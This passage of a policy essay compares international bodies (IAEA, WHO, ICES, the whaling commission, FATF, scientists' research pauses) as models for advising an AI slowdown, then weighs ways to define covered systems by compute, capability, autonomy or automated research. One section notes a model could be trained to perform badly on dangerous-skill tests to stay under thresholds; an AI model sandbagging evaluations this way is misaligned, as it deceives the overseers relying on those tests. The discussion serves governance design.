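The IAEA's separation between inspectors and governments would also suit an AI body. In the grid example, the embedded evaluators would report the dangerous skill, just as inspectors report missing uranium. A council of governments would then decide whether to advise a delay. Like the IPCC's authors, the evaluators could stay out of the argument over costs.

An AI body could also copy the referral process, but it would need deadlines. A 15-month deferral would be more than twice as long as the six-month delay in the grid example. The founding agreement could require the technical staff to send an urgent finding to the council within three days, and the council to vote within ten. It could also make the finding public if the council failed to vote. Some diplomats would object that a fixed deadline leaves less room for quiet negotiation. That is a real drawback,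 but the extra time achieved little in Iran's case.

The IAEA also shows the value of standing inspectors. They know how a plant normally operates, so they are more likely to notice a change, and their regular visits cause no alarm. If a body had to negotiate access after every worrying report, each request would look like an accusation, as Blix's request did to North Korea.

Nuclear material is much easier to keep track of than AI models. Plutonium is scarce, producing it takes large facilities, and the work leaves traces that inspectors can find years later. Stealing plutonium also leaves the plant with less of it, while copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. AI chips are the nearest equivalent to nuclear material, though people disagree about how well inspectors could track them.

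The political bargain would be even harder to copy. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out most of the NPT together because both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The strictest safeguards fall on countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian facilities they choose to offer. An AI body would have to inspect the United States and China first, since most of the leading AI companies are there, and neither country has ever accepted IAEA safeguards on its nuclear weapons programme.

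The two governments could start with something like the Geneva conference, giving a joint group of experts seven weeks to work out which parts of a slowdown each side could detect. Neither government would have to commit to slowing down, and the experts could begin without a treaty or a new organisation.

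## When other international bodies have advised a stop, who obeyed?

The Geneva experts of 1958 only had to judge whether a control system could detect a secret nuclear test, but a body that advised an AI slowdown would have to ask people to hold back. People have responded to such requests in very different ways. One study of years after 2002 found that every time scientists advised European ministers to stop fishing certain stocks completely, the ministers refused. In 1974, a group of biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain genetic experiments, and no one is known to have refused.

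### Travel advice in health emergencies

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a procedure close to what an AI body would need. Under the International Health Regulations, which 196 countries have joined, governments must report dangerous outbreaks. The WHO's director-general consults an emergency committee of outside experts, then decides whether to declare an international emergency. A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless the director-general extends them. Countries don't have to follow these recommendations, but a government that seriously disrupts travel, for instance by refusing entry, is supposed to send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours.

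The WHO has occasionally advised people to stop travelling. In April 2003, during the SARS epidemic, it recommended postponing inessential trips to Hong Kong, Toronto and several other places. Visitor arrivals in Hong Kong fell by about two-thirds in May compared with a year earlier, though fear of the disease would have kept many people away anyway. Canada protested, and the WHO lifted its warning about Toronto within a week.

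More often, the WHO asks governments not to restrict travel, because a country that expects a boycott has a reason to hide its outbreak. This request is harder to comply with, because each government must accept what looks like a risk to its own people for the sake of a system that protects everyone.

In August 2014 the WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa and advised against general travel bans. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, checked the rules of 187 countries the following spring and found that 58 (31 percent) had exceeded or disregarded the advice. Forty-three barred foreigners who had recently been in the affected countries, and the other 15 imposed quarantine, medical certificates or similar conditions. The 43 included small Caribbean islands that a single case might have overwhelmed,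 but also Australia, Canada and one European country.

More than two-thirds of governments followed the advice, when few of them had seen a case. The WHO relied on peer pressure and publicity to persuade the rest, and Rhymer and Speare considered the lack of a clear penalty a weakness of the regulations.

Compliance collapsed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020 and recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. By then more than 60 percent of its members had adopted some travel measure, and by 18 March all 194 had (Grépin, Song and colleagues, 2024). Some of these measures were only temperature checks, which did not contradict the advice. But most of the early adopters had gone beyond such checks before the declaration, and by the end of the year 56 percent of members had completely closed their land, sea or air borders.

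The declaration may even have made things worse. Grépin and colleagues cite evidence that the WHO's announcements prompted many countries to restrict travel, so governments seem to have reacted to the alarm and ignored the accompanying advice. If an AI body declared a danger and recommended a measured response, governments might likewise react to the declaration without following the recommendation.

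The advice was also unclear. *An analysis of WHO's Temporary Recommendations on international travel and trade measures* (Worsnop, Nass and colleagues, 2023) compared the WHO's guidance in all seven emergencies up to then and found it inconsistent and hard to relate to countries' legal obligations. The WHO accepted that short restrictions early in an outbreak could give countries a few days to prepare (Chatham House, *Does Restricting Travel During a Pandemic Work?*, 2020). A government could therefore reasonably conclude that its own ban was an exception.

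Some of the governments that ignored the WHO in 2020 may have made a sensible decision. *Quasi-experimental evaluation of national border closures on COVID-19 transmission* found that total border closures slowed the spread for a time, although their value depended on what governments did with the extra weeks. A WHO (2026) guideline still advises against travel restrictions for influenza, but rates the certainty of the evidence as "very low". A low compliance rate therefore does not always mean that governments ignored good advice.

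The duty to explain helped little. Many governments never officially told the WHO about their measures, and the WHO does not publish the reports it does receive, so Grépin and colleagues had to rely mainly on the media. A government feels little pressure from an explanation that its rivals and voters cannot read. If an AI body asked companies to comply or explain, it would need the right to publish their explanations.

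WHO members amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect for most of them on 19 September 2025. The director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency" as well as the older kind of emergency, and a new committee supports implementation. The South Centre (2025) notes that the amendments do not give the WHO any new powers. The United States rejected them and left the organisation in January 2026.

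An Ebola epidemic tested the amended rules in May 2026. On 17 May the WHO's director-general declared an emergency over the disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The WHO advised countries that day not to close their borders or restrict travel or trade, according to its regional office for the Americas (PAHO 2026). An American entry ban took effect on 18 May, according to CDC's *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States*. The emergency committee met on 19 May, and on 22 May the WHO issued formal recommendations that again advised against suspending flights or refusing entry (WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)).

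By 28 May, 15 countries had imposed some form of restriction, according to the head of Africa's public health agency, quoted in *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises* (Cullinan, 2026). In June the director-general visited Uganda and publicly asked governments to reconsider (allAfrica, *Uganda*, 2026). The United States instead urged European countries to copy its ban. The European Commission replied that there was no evidence that further border measures were needed (Polity, *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises*, 2026). In July the United States tightened its restrictions (Citizen Digital, *Africa CDC says US should lift Ebola travel restrictions on Uganda*, 2026).

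Fifteen countries is far fewer than the 58 of 2015, but the count came only 11 days after the declaration. The WHO issued detailed recommendations within five days of the declaration, which shows that an international body can advise within the time an AI emergency would allow, although the American ban came before the committee had met.

### Fishing quotas and the advice to catch nothing

The record for fisheries is much longer and includes both the advised catch and the quota for each year. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific organisation, estimates how many fish are left in each stock and advises how many tonnes fleets can take. The European Commission then proposes quotas, and ministers from EU countries set them in a closed meeting, as the New Economics Foundation's *Landing the Blame* (2015) describes.

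*Fisheries mismanagement* (O'Leary, Smart and colleagues, 2011) compared ICES's catch advice with the quotas ministers set for 11 fish stocks from 1987 to 2011. Ministers exceeded the advice in 68 percent of decisions, by an average of 33 percent.

Scientists advised a complete stop to fishing much more often after 2002, but ministers never followed that advice, according to *Politics is driving fish stocks to collapse* (2011), an article about the study. In the best-known case, ICES repeatedly advised a zero catch for North Sea cod in the early 2000s, and ministers cut the quota sharply but kept the fishery open.

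The ministers had understandable reasons. Cod are caught in the same nets as haddock and whiting, so boats banned from landing cod can hardly fish for the other two. (An AI body might face the same difficulty, since a training run that improves a dangerous skill usually improves many useful ones.) A low quota also costs fishing towns money immediately, while the fish take years to recover and boats from every country will share them. O'Leary said that politicians often point to uncertainty in the science to avoid cuts, and that each defends their own country's fleet.

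O'Leary and colleagues also ran a simulation in which exceeding the advice made stocks very likely to collapse within 40 years. The fisheries scientists Cook, Needle and Fernandes responded to this simulation in *Comment on "Fisheries Management"*. The compliance figures do not depend on the simulation.

Those figures improved later. The New Economics Foundation's *Landing the Blame* (2017), which covered all EU waters, found that ministers set seven out of ten quotas above the advice between 2001 and 2016. The average excess fell from 42 percent to 12 percent over that period. A 2016 journal article by Carpenter and colleagues, also called *Landing the blame*, put the average excess for 2001 to 2015 at 20 percent. Denmark and Britain gained the most extra tonnes, and Spain and Portugal had the largest percentage increases.

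Part of the improvement probably came from the law. O'Leary had predicted in 2011 that ministers would not follow the science "without a legal remit". Two years later the EU adopted a legal target of fishing all stocks sustainably by 2020. But the excess had begun to shrink before then, so the law cannot be the whole explanation. Some stocks had also started to recover, which allowed scientists to recommend larger catches and made their advice easier to accept.

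Ministers still resist advice to stop completely. For 2026, ICES advised catching no cod in the North Sea and nearby waters, but the EU, Britain and Norway agreed to cut the limit by 44 percent. ICES also advised cutting the mackerel catch by about 70 percent, and four of the main fishing countries agreed on a cut of about 48 percent.

These decisions should count as partial compliance, since governments would hardly have cut the cod catch by almost half if nobody had advised them to stop. In the grid example, a company that waited three months instead of six would still give the electricity companies half the time they needed. Partial compliance would help less if the danger came from the first company to release its model, because the other two could wait the full six months without preventing it.

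Canada waited too long to stop cod fishing off Newfoundland and Labrador. For 1989, scientists advised a catch of 125,000 tonnes, and the government allowed 235,000. In July 1992, with the stock close to collapse, Canada closed the fishery and put some 30,000 people out of work. Officials expected the closure to last two years, but the government did not lift it until 2024, and then allowed only a small catch. The scientists had also overestimated the stock for much of the 1980s, so following their advice all along might not have saved the stock.

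### The whaling moratorium

Whaling is the clearest case of an international body stopping most of an industry. In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Its scientific committee had not recommended a blanket stop. Most members no longer hunted whales, and many of them thought the scientists' estimates were too uncertain to justify any hunting.

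The whaling moratorium was binding, but any member could exempt itself by objecting within 90 days. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, so the moratorium did not formally apply to the countries that did most of the whaling.

The whaling moratorium worked anyway, largely because of pressure from the United States. A 1979 American law required the government to cut a country's fishing rights in American waters by at least half if that country undermined the Commission. Japan's fish catch off Alaska was worth far more than its whales. In 1984 Japan agreed to give up commercial whaling by 1988 and to withdraw its objection, and in return the United States withheld the penalty. Peru had already withdrawn its objection, and the Soviet Union stopped commercial whaling in 1987.

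Whalers killed more than 10,000 whales a year in the early 1980s. By the end of the decade the figure was a few hundred, apart from subsistence hunts by indigenous peoples, and it has generally stayed below 2,000 since. The moratorium was only part of the reason. Catches had already fallen steeply from more than 60,000 a year in the early 1960s, because whalers had depleted whale stocks and the Commission had tightened its limits. By 1982 the industry was small and in decline, which made it much easier to close.

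American pressure also weakened with time. The United States was reserving the fish in its waters for its own fishermen, so Japan soon had little access left to lose. In 1987 Japan began killing whales under a treaty clause that allows hunting for research, and it sold the meat. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under its old objection. The US government formally found that Norway was undermining the Commission, but President Clinton did not impose sanctions.

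The Commission had promised to review the moratorium by 1990. Its scientists developed a cautious method for calculating safe catches, and members accepted it in 1994 but never used it to reopen commercial hunting, because many of them now opposed whaling altogether. Iceland left in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Japan left in 2019 and now hunts in its own waters. Both complained that a body founded to manage whaling now forbade it. Supporters of the moratorium can point to the strong recovery of several whale populations. The whaling countries thought they had agreed to a delay, and a company or government that agreed to an AI pause would want to know whether it was accepting a delay or a permanent ban.

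Whaling is fairly easy to observe, since factory ships are large and the meat has to reach a market. Even so, the Soviet Union hid catches of about 180,000 whales from the Commission between the late 1940s and the 1970s by sending false reports. Cheating became much harder after 1972, when governments began putting observers from other countries on whaling ships. Their role was similar to that of the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan.

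### Lists that move money

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. Its power comes from publishing two lists, which it revises three times a year.

The procedure starts with an evaluation by experts from other governments, who check both a country's laws and whether officials enforce them. A country that does badly usually gets about a year to improve. If it fails to improve, the FATF places it on the "grey list" and agrees with its government on an action plan that sets a deadline for each item. Once the government has finished the plan, assessors visit to confirm the reforms, and the members vote to remove the country from the list. The worst cases, at present North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, go on the "black list", and the FATF asks its members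 to take measures against them.

Grey-listing carries no such request, and the damage comes from banks. A bank in London or New York has to check risky customers more carefully, and regulators may fine it heavily if it misses something. When a country joins the grey list, payments to and from it take more paperwork and earn the bank less. Some banks raise their prices and others drop the customers. The EU also generally adds grey-listed countries to its own high-risk list, which requires European banks to carry out extra checks.

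Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 to predict what would have happened without the listing, which is difficult because countries with weak financial controls often have other troubles that put investors off. Olga Balakina and colleagues studied cross-border bank flows up to 2014 and found no general effect from the FATF's blacklisting. The IMF figure is therefore best read as a sign that the effect can be large.

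Most governments listed by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) have done what it asked. By late 2024 it had publicly listed more than 110 countries and territories, and more than 80 of them had made the requested reforms and come off the lists. Pakistan, listed in 2018, completed its 34 items and came off in 2022. South Africa came off in October 2025 after less than three years. Some of these reforms may exist mainly on paper, and nobody knows how much they have reduced money laundering.

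The lists have much less effect on countries that have powerful allies or do not depend on foreign banks. North Korea has been blacklisted for well over a decade. The FATF has never listed the United States, although its evaluators found in 2016 that American rules on revealing the real owners of companies fell badly short. Ukraine has asked the FATF several times to blacklist Russia. The members suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but could not agree on listing it.

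Countries also have more economic reason to comply with the FATF than companies would have to slow down. A country on the grey list has to pass laws and hire investigators, but its economy is better off afterward. A company that slows down gives up revenue and perhaps its lead.

### Scientists who paused their own work

The scientists who paused genetic experiments in 1974 did so without the backing of an international body. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

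In July 1974 Berg and ten other leading researchers, writing on behalf of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a letter in which they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They also called for an international meeting early the next year to decide how to proceed. Most other genetic research could continue, though they urged caution with animal DNA.

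About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with rules that matched precautions to the danger. Harmless experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, riskier ones needed sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and the most dangerous remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the rules into formal guidelines in 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants. *International AI Institutions* cites a review by Gutierrez and others that counts the Asilomar guidelines among the more successful examples of soft law.

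The pause therefore lasted about seven months, with no known breach. The researchers who could do the experiments were few and mostly knew one another. Several of those who asked for the pause were giving up their own work, which made it hard to accuse them of holding back rivals. The researchers affected could also do plenty of other research in the meantime. No industry yet stood to lose money, as Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, was founded only in 1976.

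Compliance slipped a little once money and prizes were at stake. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version. The NIH relaxed its rules considerably over the next few years, as experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared.

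The second pause began in January 2012. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but did not spread easily between people. A US advisory board recommended that journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. On 20 January, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced they would stop such experiments for 60 days to allow time for discussion.

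The 60-day pause lasted a year. In February, participants at a WHO meeting favoured publishing the studies in full. The American board changed its position in March, and both papers had appeared by the end of June. The researchers continued their pause while governments worked out safety rules, then ended it in January 2013, arguing that it had served its purpose and that the research could help countries prepare for a pandemic. Those with American funding still had to wait for the government to finish its own rules.

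Critics replied that the researchers had decided when to stop and restart the work, even though their own careers depended on the decision. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This pause lasted until December 2017 because the government controlled the money, whereas the scientists' pause had lasted only as long as they thought it reasonable.

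### Which conditions recur?

| Request | Who had to act | Cost of ignoring it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO travel advice | Nearly every government | Criticism | 31 percent departed from it over Ebola in 2014–15; far more did over COVID-19 |
| ICES catch advice | EU fisheries ministers | Fewer fish later; after 2013, pressure from a legal target | 68 percent of quotas too high for 11 stocks, 1987–2011; smaller excesses later |
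| Whaling moratorium | A handful of whaling countries | Loss of American fishing rights | Catches fell from over 10,000 a year to under 2,000; three countries still hunt commercially |
| FATF grey and black lists | One listed government at a time | Costlier banking and lost investment | More than 80 of over 110 listed countries and territories reformed |
| Genetic experiments, 1974–75 | A small number of laboratories | Lost standing among colleagues | No known breach in seven months |
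| Bird flu experiments, 2012–13 | 39 researchers who volunteered | Lost standing, perhaps lost grants | No known breach; a 60-day pause lasted a year |

People followed requests to stop more often when only a few had to act. Nearly all the scientists asked to stop in 1974 could have fitted into one conference centre, whereas the WHO needs some 190 governments to keep their borders open while their neighbours close theirs. But small numbers are not enough. The ministers who allowed more fishing than advised also fitted into one room, and meeting in private helped them trade favours.

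Seeing what countries do helps only if somebody responds. The travel bans of 2020 were public, and no country was penalized for them. Penalties also depend on detection, so American sanctions would have been useless against the whale catches that the Soviet Union hid.

Of the factors in the table, a penalty from someone other than the organisation making the request best separates the successes from the failures. In whaling, the United States threatened Japan's fishing rights, and in finance, banks raised costs for grey-listed countries. ICES and the WHO had no outside party to penalise those who ignored them. The two scientists' pauses are partial exceptions, although researchers depend heavily on their colleagues' good opinion and on public grants.

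A stated end date probably makes people more willing to begin a pause, but pauses often run past it. The bird flu pause lasted six times as long as planned, Canada's cod closure was meant to last two years and lasted 32, and the whaling moratorium is still in force more than three decades after its 1990 review. The 1974 pause kept roughly to its schedule, perhaps because its organisers had arranged a meeting at which participants would have to decide what to do next.

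How much each group stood to lose may explain who obeyed as much as any of these conditions does. Biologists in 1974 lost a few months on some of their experiments, and Japan's whaling was worth less than its fishing off Alaska. The fishing towns, by contrast, would have lost their main income. On this view, the penalties and deadlines mattered less than they seem to, because people mostly stopped when they had little to lose. None of these cases provides a fair test, which would require a profitable, fast-growing industry to have held back its main product on an outside body's advice.

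Six requests from five fields are too few to show which condition made actors comply. The conditions also tend to occur together, since a small group of actors is easier to watch and to punish. And the cases are skewed toward successes, since historians write about Asilomar and the whaling moratorium partly because they succeeded. A call for a pause that everyone ignored may have left no record beyond a letter in an old journal, so such requests probably fail more often than those in the table did.

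## How would the body define the class of systems to be slowed?

The requests described above specified what people had to stop. Fisheries scientists advised on particular stocks, and the biologists of 1974 described two kinds of experiment. Frontier AI systems are harder to distinguish from other AI systems. In the grid example, the body asks three companies not to train models larger than the ones the evaluators tested. A company could comply and still produce a more dangerous model by training one of the same size with better methods.

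The body could define the class by training compute, by measured capability, by traits such as autonomy, or by how companies develop their models.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For most language models it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). Each parameter takes about two operations per token to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs

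6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

That is just above the threshold in American state law. California, New York and Illinois all set it at 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and Davis Polk and Digital Policy Alert give 1 January 2027 as the date for New York and Illinois. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add a smaller model to the class, for instance after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

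These laws mainly require developers to assess risks, publish safety plans and report incidents. None of them limits how much anyone may train, so a body that borrowed their thresholds would use them for a much more demanding purpose.

Training compute is a practical basis for asking developers not to train a system, because they can estimate it before they start. Scholefield and colleagues describe it as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination. Compute alone is a poor measure of danger. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's models fell below California's compute threshold in 2025, although US government testers found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

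A developer who wanted to stay below 10^26 in the example above could cut the training data by a fifth, bringing the total to 9.6 × 10^25. The model would be slightly worse, but the developer could compensate by letting it work longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately may need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. None of the legal thresholds counts the computing power used to run a model.

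Developers can also build on existing models, either by training a small model on a large one's answers (distillation) or by fine-tuning a finished model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The American state laws add fine-tuning compute to the original total, but this does not help if the original total was well below the threshold.

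### How quickly a compute line goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports published estimates that the computation needed falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At the low end, matching the model in the example a year later would take only 4 × 10^25 operations, and the new model would not be covered in California.

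| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Operations needed after one year | Falls below 10^26 after | Falls below 10^25 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^25 | 2 months | 27 months |
| 10-fold | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1 month | 13 months |
| 60-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 16 days | 7 months |

To keep covering systems with the same capability, the body would have to lower its threshold by about 9 percent a month at the slowest of these rates and 29 percent a month at the fastest. Nobody knows which rate is right, so the body could easily lower the threshold too little or too much.

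These gains in training efficiency are different from the falling price of using a model. The body could not use that price to adjust a limit on training, because the price also drops when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits.

A fixed compute threshold will also cover too many models over time, because developers keep buying more chips. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but Crowell & Moring cites forecasts of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be ordinary products by then, while some models below the threshold will have the capabilities that worried people about frontier models in 2026.

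*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead sets its boundary by time, at 12 months behind the leading systems, though it acknowledges that such lines also have problems. The boundary moves as the leading systems advance, so no one has to update it. But a model that drops out of the class after a year is just as dangerous as before, unless people have used that year to prepare for it.

### Measured capability

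A capability threshold covers any system that can do a specified dangerous task, however its developer trained it. In the grid example, the class would include every model that can take over the control software without human help. A small model from a company nobody was watching could therefore be covered, while a huge model that could not hack well would be left out.

The US government has begun to define a class this way. In a June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers take part voluntarily. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to prepare a model for it. But China would be unlikely to hold back a model because of its score on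 a secret American test, so an international body would need tests that both governments could run.

The companies' own capability thresholds do not match. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared their rules on cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target from start to finish. Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model is expected to cause. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. If the body asked each company to wait once it crossed its own "critical" threshold, the companies would stop at different points, and the one with the vaguest threshold would probably stop last.

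Tests can only detect dangers that somebody thought to test for. They also come late, since a company has to train a model before anyone can test it. The body could address the second problem by using one model's test results to decide whether the company may train the next.

A developer could keep a model just below a capability threshold by training it to do badly on the tested skill, or by submitting it without the software tools that customers would later attach. It could also sell two models that each do half of a dangerous task. The body would therefore have to test models with good tools attached and have testers try to bring out the skill, but even these tests would not be fully reliable.

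### Autonomy and long-term planning

Some proposals would restrict systems based on how they behave, regardless of the subjects they are good at. *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, a 2024 paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, called for a ban on "long-term planning agents" until developers could show they were safe. These were systems that carry out complex, multi-step strategies and form internal goals that their developers cannot see.

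This definition directly addresses the fear of losing control, and a small model could meet it. But the part about planning now describes ordinary commercial products, so a class based on planning alone would cover much of the industry. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI's agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. Nobody can reliably test for hidden goals, so a class that required proof of them might cover no systems.

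The body could define the class by the length of task that a system can finish unaided, which is relatively easy to measure. If the limit were 40 hours, a developer could avoid it by splitting a 100-hour project into three parts and having each agent leave notes for the next, or by requiring a person to click "continue" once a day. Autonomy also depends partly on the surrounding software, so an outside programmer could turn an uncovered model into a covered system over a weekend. A rule about autonomy would probably work better as a condition on how people deploy systems than as a limit on which models they train.

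### How a company develops its models

If the main worry is recursive self-improvement, the body could define the class by how the models are produced. That definition would cover a company that handed its research over to AI, even if each of its models was small and passed every test.

American legislators have started to write such rules. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House of Representatives published in early December 2026, would let the government's AI testing centre make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". The centre could also require a stated level of human oversight. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called the draft the first bill to tackle pacing directly, but noted that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

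The body could limit the share of AI research that AI does, but it would have to specify how to measure that share. Suppose that at one company AI writes 95 percent of the code, runs 70 percent of the experiments and chooses 10 percent of the projects. The company would exceed a 50 percent limit if the body counted code or experiments, but not if it counted project choices. The company could also stay under the limit by hiring people to approve AI suggestions they barely read. Counting the projects in which a person made a real decision would be more useful, though auditors would have to examine individual cases.

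Anterola and colleagues suggest measuring results instead. They would build an index of AI progress, work out its normal trend and check whether a new model breaks that trend. They found that this approach covers what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say about automated research. It also means nobody needs to prove how much of the work AI did. But a company can also break the trend by buying many more chips, or appear to stay on it by keeping its best model in-house.

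A similar gap affects the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November for "significantly more capable" models. If the threshold is a 10-point gain on some index, a company could release three models in a row, each 6 points above the last, and never have to wait. The rule should count the total gain since the last model that was subject to the waiting period.

### Strength of evidence and size of risk

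A body that classified AI systems would also have to decide what its label meant. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, classifies chemicals, foods and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Those in Group 1 can, those in Group 2A probably can and those in Group 2B possibly can. For those in Group 3, the evidence is too weak to tell.

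These groups describe hazard, the ability to cause harm in some circumstances, rather than risk, which also depends on how potent something is and how many people are exposed to it. In 2015 IARC put processed meat in Group 1, which already included tobacco smoking, and many newspapers reported that bacon was as bad as cigarettes. But IARC cited estimates that diets high in processed meat lead to about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, compared with about a million from tobacco.

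An IARC listing doesn't require any country to act, but some laws refer to the list. After IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, California law required the state to add it to a list of chemicals that need a warning, although the US Environmental Protection Agency thought it unlikely to cause cancer. A federal appeals court blocked the warning in 2023. Tens of thousands of people also sued the manufacturer, and in 2020 its owner, Bayer, agreed to pay around $10 billion to settle most of the claims. An AI body's label could likewise have expensive effects that its experts never recommended.

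For AI, the difference between hazard and risk is clearest in how a developer releases a model. Anterola and colleagues estimate harm by multiplying the number of attempted attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed and each success costs $10 million, for a total of $200 million. If a new model helps them make 3,000 attempts and succeed in 3 percent of them, the total rises to $900 million, so the model has added $700 million in annual harm.

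That figure is for a model that anyone can pay to use through the developer's website. If only vetted customers have access, the added harm might be a fifth as large, or $140 million. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to copy and alter, it might be three times as large, or $2.1 billion. (All these numbers are invented, and Anterola and colleagues say that their own are also only illustrations.) The hazard is the same in all three cases, so all three would get the same label under a system like IARC's.

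The body would often lack the numbers to rank risks. Anterola and colleagues found the public evidence on biological weapons too thin to set any threshold by expected harm. Experts might still agree that a model can help someone make a weapon, even if they cannot say how often anyone would. The body could publish such a hazard finding as soon as it had one and add an estimate of the risk where possible. It should keep the two separate, because a government cannot judge how long a delay is worth from a hazard finding alone, even a strong one.

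### Listings that bind states

Listings have much more legal force under the UN drug treaties. A WHO expert committee reviews a substance's harms and medical uses, and the WHO then recommends which schedule, or control list, it belongs on. The 53 governments on the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs vote on the recommendation, which needs a simple majority under the 1961 treaty and two-thirds under the 1971 treaty on psychotropic drugs. Once a drug is on the main schedule of the 1961 treaty, member countries must limit its production, trade and use to medicine and science. American law requires the attorney general to control a drug if the treaty demands it.

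The Commission does not always follow the WHO's scientific advice. In January 2019 the WHO recommended taking cannabis off the strictest schedule. Governments postponed the vote until December 2020, then agreed by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. They rejected the WHO's other proposals on cannabis. Dividing the work this way keeps the scientists out of the political decision, but in this case the decision took nearly two years.

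If the body listed AI models by name, developers could evade the list by altering a model, which they can do in days. Drug regulators face a slower version of this problem. When governments ban one molecule, chemists sell a slightly different one with much the same effect. China responded in 2019 by controlling all drugs related to fentanyl as a single class. Another family of opioids, the nitazenes, spread in several countries, and China put those under class-wide control in 2025.

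The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this problem better by banning any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on one of the Convention's three lists. Chlorine is on none of them, but using it as a weapon in Syria still violated the Convention. The lists, called schedules, only determine how closely governments and inspectors watch a chemical. Schedule 1 contains substances with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some industrial uses. Companies must declare them above set amounts and accept inspections, and countries may not trade them with non-members. Schedule 3 applies lighter rules to chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene.

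An AI agreement could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention by defining the danger in general terms and using compute and test scores only to decide who must report and accept inspection. A developer who stayed just below a threshold would avoid some paperwork but could still be asked to stop. A general definition is harder to apply to AI than to chemicals, because the Convention relies on what people intend to do with a chemical, while an AI developer may intend no harm and still build something dangerous.

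### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. The largest of these open-weight models take up about a terabyte, Barnett notes, and fit on a cheap hard drive. Once people have copied the files, no one can find and delete them all. If the three companies in the grid example hold back until October and a fourth publishes an equally dangerous model in July, grid operators lose three months.

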